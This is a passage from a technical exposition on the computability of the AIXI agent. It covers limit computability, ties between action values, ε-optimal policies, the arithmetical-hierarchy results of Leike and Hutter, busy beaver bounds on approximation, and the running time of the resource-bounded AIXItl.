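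In the example with two programs and a horizon of 1, left had a score of 0.1 and right had a score of 0.125. The machine can find the better action by asking about both scores at a series of thresholds, halving the remaining interval each time:

| Threshold q | Is left's score above q? | Is right's score above q? |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | No | No |
| 1/4 | No | No |
| 1/8 | No | No |
| 1/16 | Yes | Yes |
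| 3/32 | Yes | Yes |
| 7/64 | No | Yes |

After 12 questions, the machine has determined that right is better. It would have needed the same number even if computing each score had required a planning tree with a billion futures. The number of questions now depends on the gap between the scores rather than on the horizon. If the scores differed by only 2^(−100), the machine might need about 100 thresholds. If they were equal, it would never stop.

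Ties are one reason Leike and Hutter place exact AIXI higher in the arithmetical hierarchy than the values it compares. The agent can take either of two tied actions, but detecting a tie is hard. For a finite lifetime, a halting oracle is enough to compute the values to any precision, while the upper bound they give for the exact policy is one level higher.

With an oracle at that higher level, the machine could choose between two actions by asking a single question, whether left's score is at least as high as right's. But it still has to write the question down, and the question includes the history, so the number of steps grows with k. We could let the oracle read the history by itself and count no steps for that either, but then the oracle would be making the whole choice. Any function takes one step on a machine that has an oracle for it, no matter how hard the function is.

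### The finite size of real computers

A real computer has limited memory. Aaronson notes that a machine with B bits of memory must, within 2^B steps, either halt or return to an earlier configuration, in which case it repeats itself forever. So every program that halts on a given computer does so within a fixed number of steps. This would hold even for a computer that used all the bits in the observable universe.

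If this were enough for constant time, every program that halts would run in constant time, and the term would not distinguish adding two numbers from searching the whole game tree of chess. Aaronson illustrates what would be lost with two comparisons: reading a 400-page book versus reading every possible 400-page book, and writing down a thousand-digit number versus counting up to it. All four tasks are finite, but writing the number takes a thousand steps, while counting to it takes at least 10^999. To express such differences in general, complexity theorists study how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, and they can do this only if they don't fix the size of the computer in advance.

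The bound of 2^B wouldn't give AIXI a running time anyway. It applies to programs that halt on a computer that can only read histories up to some length. For those histories, the computer could at best store a finite table, so the argument about a fixed lifetime applies again.

### Why AIXI has no running time

Suppose some program gives AIXI's action within c steps after every history, where c is a fixed number as large as we like, say 10^100. The program would always halt with the right answer, so AIXI would be computable. But the adversarial environment shows that no program computes AIXI, so this program can't exist.

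The argument does not depend on the size of c, or on c being fixed. The same contradiction follows if the program takes k² steps in cycle k, or 2^k, or any other finite number. It also follows if the program can store information between cycles, as the programs inside AIXItl do, because the environment can start its own copy of the program in the first cycle, feed it the same percepts and get the same actions.

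If AIXI ran in constant time, a computable environment could also contain any number of copies of it. The difficulty that Meulemans and colleagues raise about environments with several AIXI agents would not arise.

A weaker version of the claim is that AIXI is computable, meaning that a program that provably halts can implement it, but is too slow to run even with all the resources of the observable universe. This is true of AIXItl with large limits, which is easy to confuse with AIXI. No program computes AIXI itself, so it has no steps to count.

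Mathematical proof offers a close parallel, which Aaronson takes from a letter Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956. No program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof in a given formal system. But a program can decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols, by checking all 2^n strings of that length. Aaronson remarks that for n = 1,000, the universe would have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the search was over. Like AIXItl, this second problem has a running time, which a better method might reduce. AIXI is like the first problem, which has no running time to reduce.

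### How much of the history AIXI needs

Even if AIXI were computable, it could not run in constant time. A program that runs for c steps can read at most c symbols of the history, and AIXI's choice of action sometimes depends on more than that.

Suppose an agent with a horizon of 1 is in the following environment. In an ordinary cycle, the agent receives a random bit as its observation and a reward of 1 if it went left. Cycles 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are tests. In a test, the correct move is left if the number of 1s observed since the last test is even, and right if it is odd. The agent receives a reward of 1 for the correct move and 0 otherwise.

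A program can compute the probabilities in this environment, so the environment has a positive weight in AIXI's mixture. With probability 1, AIXI makes only finitely many mistakes there. If it kept making them, the reward it expects from its chosen actions in those cycles would fall towards 0, because its predictions about its own actions become accurate. But the true environment would keep enough weight to hold the expected reward for the other action above some fixed positive number, so AIXI would prefer that action. So from some point on, AIXI goes left in every ordinary cycle and passes every test.

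The test in cycle 2,048 covers 1,023 random bits. A program that reads only 1,000 symbols of the history misses at least 23 of them, and a single unread bit can turn an even count into an odd one. The earlier actions and rewards don't help, because between tests the agent has always gone left and received 1. So the program can do no better than guess in this test and all later ones, which means it can't match AIXI. To pass the test in cycle k, a program has to read about half of the history.

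An agent that works incrementally could pass with a single bit of memory, which it flips whenever it observes a 1. The argument about reading therefore applies only to programs that start from the written history, while the incomputability theorem covers both kinds. The incremental agent still reads the whole history, but it spreads the reading over many cycles. *From Grind to Grasp* counts reading observations, retaining results and updating beliefs as part of an agent's work, and by that measure the agent's total work up to cycle k grows at least in proportion to k.

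### Constant time and constant factors

The word "constant" appears often in the theory of AIXI, but it usually doesn't refer to running time. For instance, the two ways of writing ξ agree up to a constant factor, but that factor relates their probabilities and has no bearing on how long anything takes to compute.

Hutter writes that one can realistically hope for an agent that needs time c·t per cycle, for some constant c, and is at least as intelligent as any program that needs time t. In his construction, c = 2^l. This constant multiplies another running time, which may itself grow. For example, a program that takes 5n² steps is within a constant factor of one that takes n² steps, but neither runs in constant time. Hutter has also described a general algorithm whose running time, apart from some added overhead, is within a constant factor of that of the fastest provably correct program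 for a given problem. If that program takes exponential time, so does the general algorithm.

Hutter compares two agents that search the whole planning tree. One knows the probabilities in its environment and can compute them in time t. The other has to use a mixture of all environments within the limits t and l, and takes about 2^l times as long. With two actions and four percepts, raising the horizon from 5 to 10 makes each agent about 32,768 times slower, but the ratio between them stays at 2^l. This constant can be very large, and is about 10^30 at l = 100.

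## The case that AIXI can be approximated in the limit

AIXI is incomputable, but Hutter pointed out when he introduced it that an algorithm can output a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action. Nobody can tell whether the guesses have settled yet, and Hutter added that they converge far too slowly to be of direct practical use.

Leike and Hutter required an ideal agent to be at least limit computable, because an ordinary machine can't approximate anything higher in the arithmetical hierarchy.

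AIXI's predictions can be approximated in the limit, and so can the values of its actions, at least under the repaired definition of value. Its exact choice of action is harder to approximate.

### Predictions

A program can predict whether y follows x by estimating the numerator and denominator of M(xy)/M(x) from below. Suppose it first finds a program of weight 1/8 that prints x and later y. It then finds a program of weight 1/4 that prints x, and finally one of weight 1/8 that prints x followed by y.

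| Stage | Estimate of M(xy) | Estimate of M(x) | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The quotient of the two estimates may rise and fall, but it converges. Each estimate rises towards a fixed number, so both eventually stop changing noticeably, and so does their quotient. This could fail only if M(x), the limit of the denominator, were 0, but M(x) is always positive because some program prints x.

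Leike and Hutter give a bound on the error. If both estimates are within δ of the true values, the quotient is off by less than

δ · (M(xy) + M(x)) / ((M(x) − δ) · M(x)).

With M(x) = 0.5, M(xy) = 0.25 and δ = 0.01, this is about 0.03. With M(x) = 0.02, M(xy) = 0.01 and the same δ, it is 1.5, which is useless for a probability. Since longer strings have smaller priors, the estimates must become more precise as the history grows. The quotient still converges for every string.

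### Values and the infinite horizon

The value of an action is a quotient too. Let γ(i) be the discount for cycle i, and let Γₖ be the sum of the discounts from cycle k onwards. If the agent plans up to cycle m, the numerator is

N(m) = max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) [γ(k)·rₖ·ξ(e₁…eₖ ‖ a₁…aₖ) + max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) [γ(k+1)·rₖ₊₁·ξ(e₁…eₖ₊₁ ‖ a₁…aₖ₊₁) + …]],

with the brackets continuing up to cycle m. To get the best available value, we let m go to infinity and divide by Γₖ times the weight of the history so far. To get the value of a particular action, we fix aₖ instead of maximising over it.

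For a fixed m, the numerator can be approximated from below, because the estimates of ξ never decrease, and neither do the results of multiplying them by nonnegative rewards, adding them up and taking maxima. The denominator can also be approximated from below if the discounts can. The value is therefore limit computable for the same reason as the prediction.

An infinite horizon does not raise the problem's level in the hierarchy, even though it adds a second limit, over m, to the one over computing steps. In general, a second limit can raise the level, since a program would have to finish the first limit before taking the next step in the second. But N(m) also never falls as m grows, because planning further ahead only adds rewards that are zero or positive, so a program can take both limits at once. At stage n, it plans n cycles ahead, using the estimates of ξ it has after n steps, and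 its results rise towards the correct numerator.

Whether an agent's values can be approximated in the limit depends on the quantity it maximises. Leike and Hutter also study knowledge-seeking agents, which maximise how much they expect to learn or how unpredictable their percepts will be. These quantities can fall when the agent looks further ahead. For a finite horizon, the agents' values are limit computable, like AIXI's. For an infinite horizon with discounting, the general upper bound is one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy.

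### Ties

Once a program can approximate the values, the obvious way to approximate AIXI is to output whichever action currently has the higher estimate. If one action is truly better, the estimates eventually separate and the output stops changing. If both actions have exactly the same value, the output may never settle:

| Stage | Left | Right | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.300 | Left |
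| 2 | 0.400 | 0.450 | Right |
| 3 | 0.490 | 0.450 | Left |
| 4 | 0.490 | 0.495 | Right |
| 5 | 0.499 | 0.495 | Left |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |

Either action would be fine here, but the program never settles on one. Hutter's remark about outputs that settle on AIXI's action doesn't cover this case.

The quantifiers show why ties are harder. "Left is better than right" means that there exist a gap and a stage after which left's estimate always leads by at least that gap. This has the form ∃∀, so it is in Σ2. "Left is at least as good as right" is the negation of "right is better than left", so it is in Π2. An agent that breaks ties by a fixed order of preference takes an action if it is better than every action earlier in the order and at least as good as every action later in the order. This rule combines Σ2 and Π2 conditions, so the policy is in Δ3. In general, Leike and Hutter prove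 that if the values are in Δn, some optimal policy is in Δn+1.

They also construct an environment in which ties make the exact policy this hard. In one version, the agent first observes random bits, and the number n of 1s before the first 0 selects a program. The agent then chooses left or right. Right gives reward 1 in every later cycle. The result of choosing left depends on a hidden number i, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4 and so on. If program n halts on input i, left also gives reward 1 in every later cycle. Otherwise the environment produces no further output.

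If program n halts on every input, both actions have a value of 1. If it fails to halt only on input 30, going left is worse by 2^(−30), about a billionth. An agent that goes left in a tie therefore goes left exactly when program n halts on every input. Whether it does is a Π2 question, and no limit computable policy can answer it for every n.

The proof relies on the rule for ties, since an agent that prefers right can go right every time and be optimal. But changing the rule doesn't make an optimal policy limit computable in every environment. Let A be the set of numbers n for which the nth program with a halting oracle prints 0 on input n, and let B be the set for which it prints 1. No limit computable policy can go right for every n in A and left for every n in B. If one did, a program with the oracle could compute which way the policy goes on the program's own number and print the digit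 that makes the policy wrong. In an environment where left has the full value unless n is in A, and right has the full value unless n is in B, every optimal policy must go right on A and left on B, however it breaks ties, so none is limit computable.

### Settling for nearly optimal actions

Leike and Hutter remark that checking whether two values are exactly equal seems a waste of resources, since a slightly worse action usually does no harm. Requiring only an ε-optimal policy, one whose value is within ε of the best possible after every history, removes the problem of ties.

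Leike and Hutter do this by rounding the values to a grid. A simpler rule that has the same effect is to keep the current action until another leads by more than a fixed margin. With a margin of 0.02, a program applying this rule to the table of estimates starts with left, switches to right at stage 2 and returns to left at stage 3. At stage 4, right leads by only 0.005, so the program stays with left, and it never switches again.

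Under this rule, the program eventually stops switching actions. Once the estimates are accurate enough, it switches only to an action whose true value is higher by some minimum amount, and this can happen only finitely often because values lie between 0 and 1. Small losses in many cycles could still add up to more than ε, so the program should use a smaller margin in each later cycle.

For every ε > 0, some ε-optimal version of AIXI with an infinite horizon is limit computable, although for some reference machines none is computable. Leike and Hutter note that ε can also shrink towards 0 over the agent's life at any computable rate, so that the policy's expected value gets ever closer to AIXI's.

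### The value function that counts only endless futures

This argument uses the repaired definition of value, which Leike and Hutter call the recursive value. Hutter's older definition, the iterative value, is a natural adaptation of the search used in games such as chess. With an infinite horizon, it ignores every reward in any future where the environment ends, though it causes no trouble if the environment is certain to continue.

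Leike and Hutter consider a choice between a reward of 1 followed by the end and a tiny reward followed by endless survival. For example, the tiny reward could be 0.01 and the discounts 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

| Last cycle m | Iterative: 1, then the end | Iterative: 0.01 and survival | Recursive: 1, then the end | Recursive: 0.01 and survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
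| 2 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

From m = 2 onwards, no future that begins with the larger reward lasts long enough to count, so the iterative value of that action is 0. The agent gives up a reward a hundred times as large in order to survive, even though survival brings no further reward. If the environment could continue after the larger reward, the agent would accept that reward only if the chance of continuing exceeded 1 per cent.

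The iterative value is also harder to approximate. With the recursive value and a computable discount, a program can bound the effect of the distant future, because rewards after cycle m can add at most their share of the total discount. With the iterative value, an ending in cycle one million cancels even the reward from cycle 1. The numerator can therefore fall as m grows, and a program can no longer combine the two limits.

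Leike and Hutter use this to build a reference mixture on which even a nearly optimal agent faces a Π2 question. Their environment copies ξ until the agent has observed n 1s followed by a 0. If the agent then goes left, it receives a reward of 1/2 in every later cycle. If it goes right, then in each later cycle the environment runs program n on the next input and gives a reward of 1 once the program halts. If the program never halts on some input, the environment outputs nothing more.

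Under the iterative value, going right in this environment is worth 1 if program n halts on every input and 0 otherwise, while going left is worth 0.5. Leike and Hutter mix the environment with ξ, giving the environment weight 0.8 and ξ weight 0.2. If program n always halts, right is better by at least 0.8 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2, even if ξ favours left as strongly as possible. If it doesn't, left is better by at least 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2. So an agent that may lose up to 1/9 in value still has to choose the correct direction for every n, which no limit computable policy can do.

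The question is much easier with the recursive value. If the discount halves in each cycle and program n halts on the first two inputs, right is worth at least 3/4 in this environment, compared with 1/2 for left, even if the program fails on a later input.

Leike and Hutter see the same pattern in the version of the Solomonoff prior that counts a program only if it prints forever.

### The results, and what they prove about AIXI

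Leike and Hutter compare AIXI with two agents that already know their environment. AIMU is the optimal agent for a known computable environment that never falls silent, and AINU is the optimal agent for a known lower semicomputable one, which may. The table gives their results for discounted rewards. A class by itself is an upper bound. "Hard" marks a lower bound: anyone who had the policy could use it to answer every question in that class. (Σ3 questions have the form ∃∀∃, and Δ4 is one level above Δ3.)

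| Agent | Value function | Exact policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMU | Recursive | Δ2 | Δ1 (computable) |
| AINU | Recursive | Δ3, Π2-hard | Δ2, Σ1-hard |
| AIXI | Recursive | Δ3, Σ1-hard | Δ2, Σ1-hard |
| AIMU | Iterative | Δ2 | Δ1 (computable) |
| AINU | Iterative | Δ4, Σ3-hard | Δ3, Π2-hard |
| AIXI | Iterative | Δ4, Π2-hard | Δ3, Π2-hard |

The lower bounds for AINU hold for particular environments, and those for AIXI hold for specially built reference machines or mixtures.

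AIMU has the same entries under both definitions because its environment never ends. If the discount is computable too, a program can find an ε-optimal action by planning only until the remaining rewards carry too little weight to matter. If the discount halves each cycle, rewards after the next ten cycles carry less than a thousandth of the remaining weight. The exact optimal policy may still be incomputable, because a program that computes two values only to finite precision may never determine whether they are equal.

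Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that, for a finite lifetime, exact AIXI is in Δ3 and some ε-optimal version is in Δ2 under both the iterative and recursive definitions. An infinite horizon raises these upper bounds by one level for iterative AIXI and leaves them unchanged for recursive AIXI.

In the abstract of their journal paper, Leike and Hutter write that AIXI is not limit computable. Their theorems prove this only for iterative AIXI with a specially built mixture. For exact recursive AIXI, the table gives only Σ1-hardness as a lower bound. The halting problem is both Σ1-hard and limit computable, so the theorems do not settle whether exact recursive AIXI is limit computable.

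The paper's history helps explain the mismatch. The same statement appears in the abstract of the 2015 conference version, which used the iterative value by default. Leike and Hutter rewrote the results in terms of the recursive value for the journal version but kept the general claim in the abstract.

The Π2-hardness of recursive AINU doesn't settle whether AIXI can be approximated in the limit. AIXI is the special case of AINU in which the environment is ξ, but the hardness proof doesn't carry over to it as it stands. The proof uses one particular environment, in which the two actions are exactly tied for some programs n. AIXI's mixture also gives weight to every other environment, so the actions would stay tied only if these other environments balanced exactly as well.

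Among their open questions, Leike and Hutter ask whether some universal mixture makes iterative AIXI face infinitely many ties, which would raise the lower bound, and whether another makes it face only finitely many, which would reduce the upper bound. They don't list the corresponding question for recursive AIXI, but the same reasoning applies. If only finitely many histories led to ties, a program could store an action for each and choose the action with the higher estimate everywhere else, so the exact policy would be limit computable.

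### What silence means for the agent

The two value functions differ only because an environment can stop producing percepts. The recursive value treats this as the end of all reward, as if the agent had died. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, they propose treating the missing probability as ignorance instead, meaning that the hypothesis has stopped making predictions and anything might happen next.

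An agent that takes this view needs a way to choose under ignorance. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a generalised average. Here it equals the lowest expected reward over all ways of assigning the missing probability to continuations of the history. If 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever. The integral then equals the recursive value, although the agent doesn't assume that it dies.

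The two readings can lead to different choices when 0 is not a possible reward. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action pays 1, while a risky one pays 2 but carries a 1/2 chance that the environment falls silent before paying. The discounts are again 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always playing safe has a value of 1. Always taking the risk has a recursive value of

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3,

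so an agent that equates silence with death plays safe. An agent that assumes the worst possible continuation still expects 1 in every cycle after the environment falls silent, because the only rewards are 1 and 2. This raises the value of always taking the risk to 4/3, and the agent prefers it to playing safe.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that values of this pessimistic kind can be approximated from below, even for goals other than a sum of rewards. The goal must be lower semicomputable, never negative, and continuous. Continuity roughly means that the very distant future matters very little. If silence means death and rewards can be negative, the value generally can't be approximated from below, because silence may spare the agent a loss.

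Lower semicomputability is a stronger property than limit computability, but Wyeth and Hutter caution that it doesn't directly improve the result about ε-optimal AIXI, for which limit computable values are enough. It also applies only to values calculated at the start. Once the agent has a history, it has to divide by the weight of that history, and successive approximations of the quotient can rise or fall.

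### Limit computable agents that explore or face each other

The same methods apply to agents that address some of AIXI's weaknesses. AIXI may never try an action it wrongly believes is bad, so Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn more than a certain amount, and otherwise acts like AIXI. In any computable environment, the average gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to 0, as long as the number of future cycles that matter grows more slowly than the agent's age.

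Leike and Hutter place exact BayesExp in Δ3 and expect that it is not limit computable, since it relies on exactly optimal policies. They replace these with nearly optimal policies whose allowed error shrinks over time. The resulting agent is limit computable, and the average gap between its value and the optimal value still shrinks to 0.

Environments that contain other agents of the same kind pose a different problem, because AIXI's mixture doesn't include them. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a reflective oracle for this problem. The oracle answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a certain output, even if the program consults the same oracle. A program could query the oracle about which of its two possible outputs is more likely and then produce the other, so any fixed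 answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random, which makes both outputs equally likely.

The first proof that such oracles exist didn't show how to construct one, but a later proof showed that one of them is limit computable. Wyeth and colleagues use this oracle to define a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses of agents who are uncertain which strategies from the class their opponents use. They show that some limit computable strategies learn to play well against each other in any computable game, even if the players don't know the rules at the start. For any ε > 0, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of the best response approaches 1 as the game goes on.

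## Whether an approximation can know how close it is

A program can produce estimates that converge to the right answer for AIXI, but no program can work out how long it must run before stopping. Hutter therefore calls AIXI "only asymptotically computable" and concludes that nobody can implement it.

Wyeth and colleagues call a function estimable if a program can approximate it to any precision chosen in advance. If a function is only limit computable, a program's approximations still converge to its value, but there is no computable bound on how long they take to reach a given precision.

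### A bound would make the function computable

Suppose a computable function φ(x, n) converges to f(x) as n grows, and another computable function b(x, ε) gives a value such that φ(x, n) is within ε of f(x) for every n ≥ b(x, ε). Then f is computable, because a program given x and ε can compute b(x, ε), print φ(x, b(x, ε)), which is within ε of f(x), and halt.

So if f is not computable, no approximation to it has a computable bound on the wait. Even a bound that overstates every wait by a factor of 10^100 would make f computable. The wait is finite for each x and ε, but no program gives a sufficient number of steps for every pair.

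M's conditional probabilities are incomputable, as the adversarial sequence shows, so no computable bound exists for them. Asking for less precision doesn't help much. If a program could give the probability of the next bit to within 0.1 after every string, another program could use it to write a sequence in which every bit has a probability of at most 0.6. The probability of the first n bits would then be at most 0.6^n, which also falls towards 0 as n grows, so the same contradiction would follow. The same argument rules out guaranteeing any error below 1/2, while always answering 1/2 guarantees an error of at most 1/2.

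### Error bars that stop shrinking

A program can bound the error in its estimate of M(x). At any stage, some programs have printed x, some have printed something incompatible with x, and the rest have printed only the beginning of x. M(x) is at least the weight of the first group and at most the combined weight of the first and third groups.

These error bars narrow as programs print more symbols, but a gap can remain forever if a program stops printing. For example, a machine might have three programs: one of weight 1/2 that prints zeros forever, one of weight 1/4 that prints ones forever, and one of weight 1/4 that prints a single 0 and then stops printing. M(00) is 1/2, but someone who only watches the output can never rule out that the third program will print another 0, so the error bars stay at 1/2 and 3/4. The error bars for the probability that a second 0 follows the first stay at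 2/3 and 1.

Solomonoff (2009) writes in *Algorithmic Probability* that after any finite computing time, we cannot know a useful upper bound on the error. We can always compute some bound, but it need not shrink to 0.

If a known environment always produces another percept, a program can compute the percepts' probabilities to any chosen accuracy. The probabilities of the possible percepts add up to 1, so the program can improve its lower estimates until they add up to at least 0.999. Each estimate is then off by at most 0.001. The discount also limits how far ahead the program has to plan, so Leike and Hutter obtain a computable ε-optimal policy for such environments.

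### A program that answers late

Suppose an agent with a horizon of 1 is choosing between left and right. The programs that match its history and have produced output for both actions give left a score of 0.0010 and right a score of 0.0008. A 10-bit program also matches the history. If the agent goes left, it immediately returns a reward of 0, but if the agent goes right, it counts to 10^(10^100) before returning a reward of 1.

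This program has weight 2^(−10), or about 0.00098, so right's true score is about 0.0018 and AIXI goes right. An approximation that runs the programs and stops before the count ends will go left. Reading the program's code could avoid the mistake, but no method of reading code works for all programs, because such a method would solve the halting problem.

A longer or more complicated history doesn't remove such programs. Any environment that matches the history has a variant that pauses before responding to an action the agent has not tried yet. If this change adds 30 bits to the program, the variant has about a billionth of the original's weight, however long the history is.

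The busy beaver function BB(n) gives the longest possible pause. It is the longest running time of any halting program of at most n bits. *Physical unknowables* explains why it has no computable upper bound. If it had one, we could solve the halting problem by running any program for longer than the bound, because a program still running then would never halt.

BB(n) eventually exceeds every computable function g(n). For any n, we can write a program that contains n, computes g(n) and then runs for more than g(n) steps before halting. Its instructions take a fixed number of bits, and storing n takes roughly 2·log₂ n more. If the instructions take 1,000 bits, the program for n = 1,100 is about 1,020 bits long. This is less than 1,100 bits, so BB(1,100) is greater than g(1,100).

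*Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity* (2017) gives another definition of the busy beaver function, as the largest number that a program of at most n bits can print. The two versions agree up to a shift in n of at most a constant, and an oracle for the halting problem makes both computable. The function also appears in the time it takes for all but a given fraction of the halting programs to halt, which Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) study in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*.

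The function also limits how quickly we can approximate a single value such as M(0), the probability that the output begins with a 0. For any program p, there is another program that runs p and prints a 0 if p halts. Suppose this second program is 20 bits longer than p. If p has 1,000 bits and will halt but is still running, the estimate of M(0) is too low by at least 2^(−1,020). So once the error is smaller than that, every halting program of up to 1,000 bits has halted, which takes at least BB(1,000) steps.

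We would know when to stop the approximation if we had a short hint, the largest multiple of 2^(−n) that is smaller than M(x). Once the estimate reached this number, the error would be at most 2^(−n). Each additional bit of the hint would halve this bound. But no program can produce these hints for every n, because it could then compute M(x).

Solomonoff thinks that this ignorance does little harm in practice. A forecaster needs to know how well a model will predict new data, not how far it is from M, and can estimate this by testing the model on held-back data. The forecaster can also easily compare models by adding each model's length to the number of bits needed to encode the data with it. This is a good answer for passive prediction, where the next observation tests every forecast. An agent has a harder problem because held-back data can't show what would have followed an action the agent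 never tried.

### A machine on which good choices solve the halting problem

An agent doesn't need to know M(0) to 1,020 binary places if it can choose good actions without that precision. But Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine on which every policy within 1/9 of the best value solves the halting problem.

They adapt the environment from their proof about the iterative value. The new version, ν, again copies ξ until the agent has observed n 1s followed by a 0, and then gives a reward of 1/2 in every later cycle if the agent goes left. If the agent goes right, ν runs program n only once, instead of on one input after another. If the program halts, the agent receives a reward of 1 in every later cycle, and if it never halts, ν outputs nothing more. The agent doesn't lose any cycles while program n runs, because cycles don't measure computing time.

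The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + ⅛ξ.

Until the agent makes this choice, every percept has the same probability under ν as under ξ, so the relative weights of ν and ξ don't change. We don't know which action has the highest value under ξ, but all these values lie between 0 and 1.

| Does program n halt? | Score for left | Score for right |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | At most ½ × ½ + ⅛ × 1 = 3/8 | At least ½ × 1 + ⅛ × 0 = 1/2 |
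| No | At least ½ × ½ + ⅛ × 0 = 1/4 | At most ½ × 0 + ⅛ × 1 = 1/8 |

In both cases, the better action's value is at least 1/8 higher than the other's. (Dividing by the total weight, 5/8, widens the gap to at least 1/5.) A policy that always stays within 1/9 of the best value must go right if program n halts and left if it doesn't. If we could compute such a policy, we could solve the halting problem by running it on a history with n 1s and a 0. That is impossible, so no such policy is computable.

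Leike and Hutter had already proved the same result for a finite lifetime that lasts at least until the cycle in which the agent makes this choice.

The gap of 1/9 depends on ν's share of the weight, and it approaches 1/2 as that share grows. But ν already has four fifths of the weight in ξ′, even though its only purpose is to pose halting questions. A more ordinary reference machine might give it a billionth, and ν would then hardly affect the agent's choice.

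The choice of machine matters less for prediction than for AIXI. Leike and Hutter point out that changing the machine changes the length of a string's shortest program by at most a constant, and the same is true of the bound on the number of mistakes M makes on a computable sequence. They show that AIXI can have no comparable guarantee, so a result for one machine may not hold for others.

### What holds on every reference machine

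Leike and Hutter's proof that no program computes AIXI applies to every reference machine, but they state the result only for exactly optimal policies. The conclusions about nearly optimal policies in this section are derived from their proof.

In the adversarial environment μ for a computable policy π, the value under ξ of continuing with π converges to 0, while the value of deviating is always at least w(μ). π's loss relative to the best policy therefore can't stay below any number smaller than w(μ). So on every reference machine, no computable policy has a loss that shrinks to 0 over time, though some limit computable policies do.

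For a fixed ε, this argument gives a contradiction only if w(μ) is greater than ε. If the program for μ has L bits, then w(μ) is about 2^(−L). With ε = 1/9, the argument excludes only policies for which L is at most 3, which is hardly any. With ε equal to one in a million, it excludes those for which L is at most 19. Since μ contains the program for π, a long enough policy always escapes. (The weight that counts is really that of μ after the history so far. This can be greater than w(μ), because experience rules out other environments.)

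On some machines, a computable policy really does stay within ε of the best value after every history it can itself produce. The dogmatic prior, which threatens a reward of 0 forever for deviating from π, gives an example. Its two parts have shares of 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). Let v be the value of continuing with π, which is the same in both parts. No policy gets more than v in the first part or more than 1 in the second, so the best value is at most

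(v + ε)/(1 + ε),

which exceeds v by less than ε. For example, if v = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the best value is at most about 0.545.

On the machine with ½ν + ⅛ξ, by contrast, a computable policy fails even on histories it can produce, because the observations alone encode an instance of the halting problem. So whether a computable policy can do nearly as well as AIXI on histories the policy can produce depends on the reference machine.

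### Histories the policy would not produce

The definition of ε-optimality also covers histories in which the agent has acted against the policy. If we include these, no computable policy is ε-optimal on any reference machine, for any ε below 1. This result is also derived, using a variant of the adversarial environment.

Let the new environment μ′ give a reward of 1 in each cycle where the agent's action differs from π's choice, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows π always receives 0, while one that always chooses a different action always receives 1.

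We can now construct a history in μ′. Whenever the value of π under the mixture is above 0.1, the agent follows π until less than 5 per cent of the remaining discount is left. The mixture assigned a probability of at least 0.05 to some positive reward during this time, but the agent received none. The probability that the mixture assigns to the whole sequence of percepts, given the agent's actions, therefore falls by at least 5 per cent. Whenever the value of the contrarian policy under the mixture is below 0.9, the agent follows that policy for a while and receives a reward of 1 at each step. The mixture assigned these rewards a probability of at most 0.95, so the probability of the whole sequence again falls by at least 5 per cent.

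This can happen only finitely often, because μ′ predicts every percept correctly, so the probability never falls below w(μ′). If w(μ′) is 2^(−20), it can happen in at most 270 trials. After the last one, π has value at most 0.1 under the mixture and the contrarian policy has value at least 0.9, so π is at least 0.8 below the best value. With stricter thresholds than 0.1 and 0.9, the loss can be as close to 1 as we like.

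This conclusion is weaker than the one for the machine with ½ν + ⅛ξ, because an incomputable policy need not solve the halting problem. Leike and Hutter leave open whether the lower bounds they prove for specially built machines hold for every reference machine. It is therefore unknown whether a policy within 1/9 of the best value would always have to solve the halting problem.

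## How running time grows once program length and computing time are capped

An agent that need not match AIXI can have a definite running time. The most direct way to build one is to keep AIXI's formula but ignore every environment whose program is too long or too slow.

### A mixture of short, fast environments

Hutter replaces ξ with a smaller mixture of environments whose programs have at most l bits and compute a probability within t steps:

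ξₜₗ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−|ρ|) · ρ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ),

where the sum runs over these programs ρ. The halting problem no longer gets in the way, because the agent stops any program that hasn't answered after t steps and leaves it out.

The cost of an action has three factors. There are about 2^l programs of the permitted length. Each may run for t steps, so one probability under the mixture takes up to 2^l·t steps. The agent needs such a probability for every future within its horizon. With |A| possible actions and |E| possible percepts, each cycle multiplies the number of futures by |A|·|E|, so there are (|A|·|E|)^h of them. The time per action is therefore of the order

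(|A|·|E|)^h · 2^l · t.

This is Hutter's figure for an optimised version. A naive version also has to turn each program's output into proper probabilities, which takes about |E|·k evaluations per program in cycle k.

The first row of the table shows an agent with two actions, four percepts and a horizon of 10. Each later row changes one number.

| Actions | Percepts | Horizon h | Length limit l | Time limit t | Steps per action |
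|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 | 1.1 × 10^18 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 2,000 | 2.3 × 10^18 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 21 | 1,000 | 2.3 × 10^18 |
| 2 | 4 | 11 | 20 | 1,000 | 9.0 × 10^18 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
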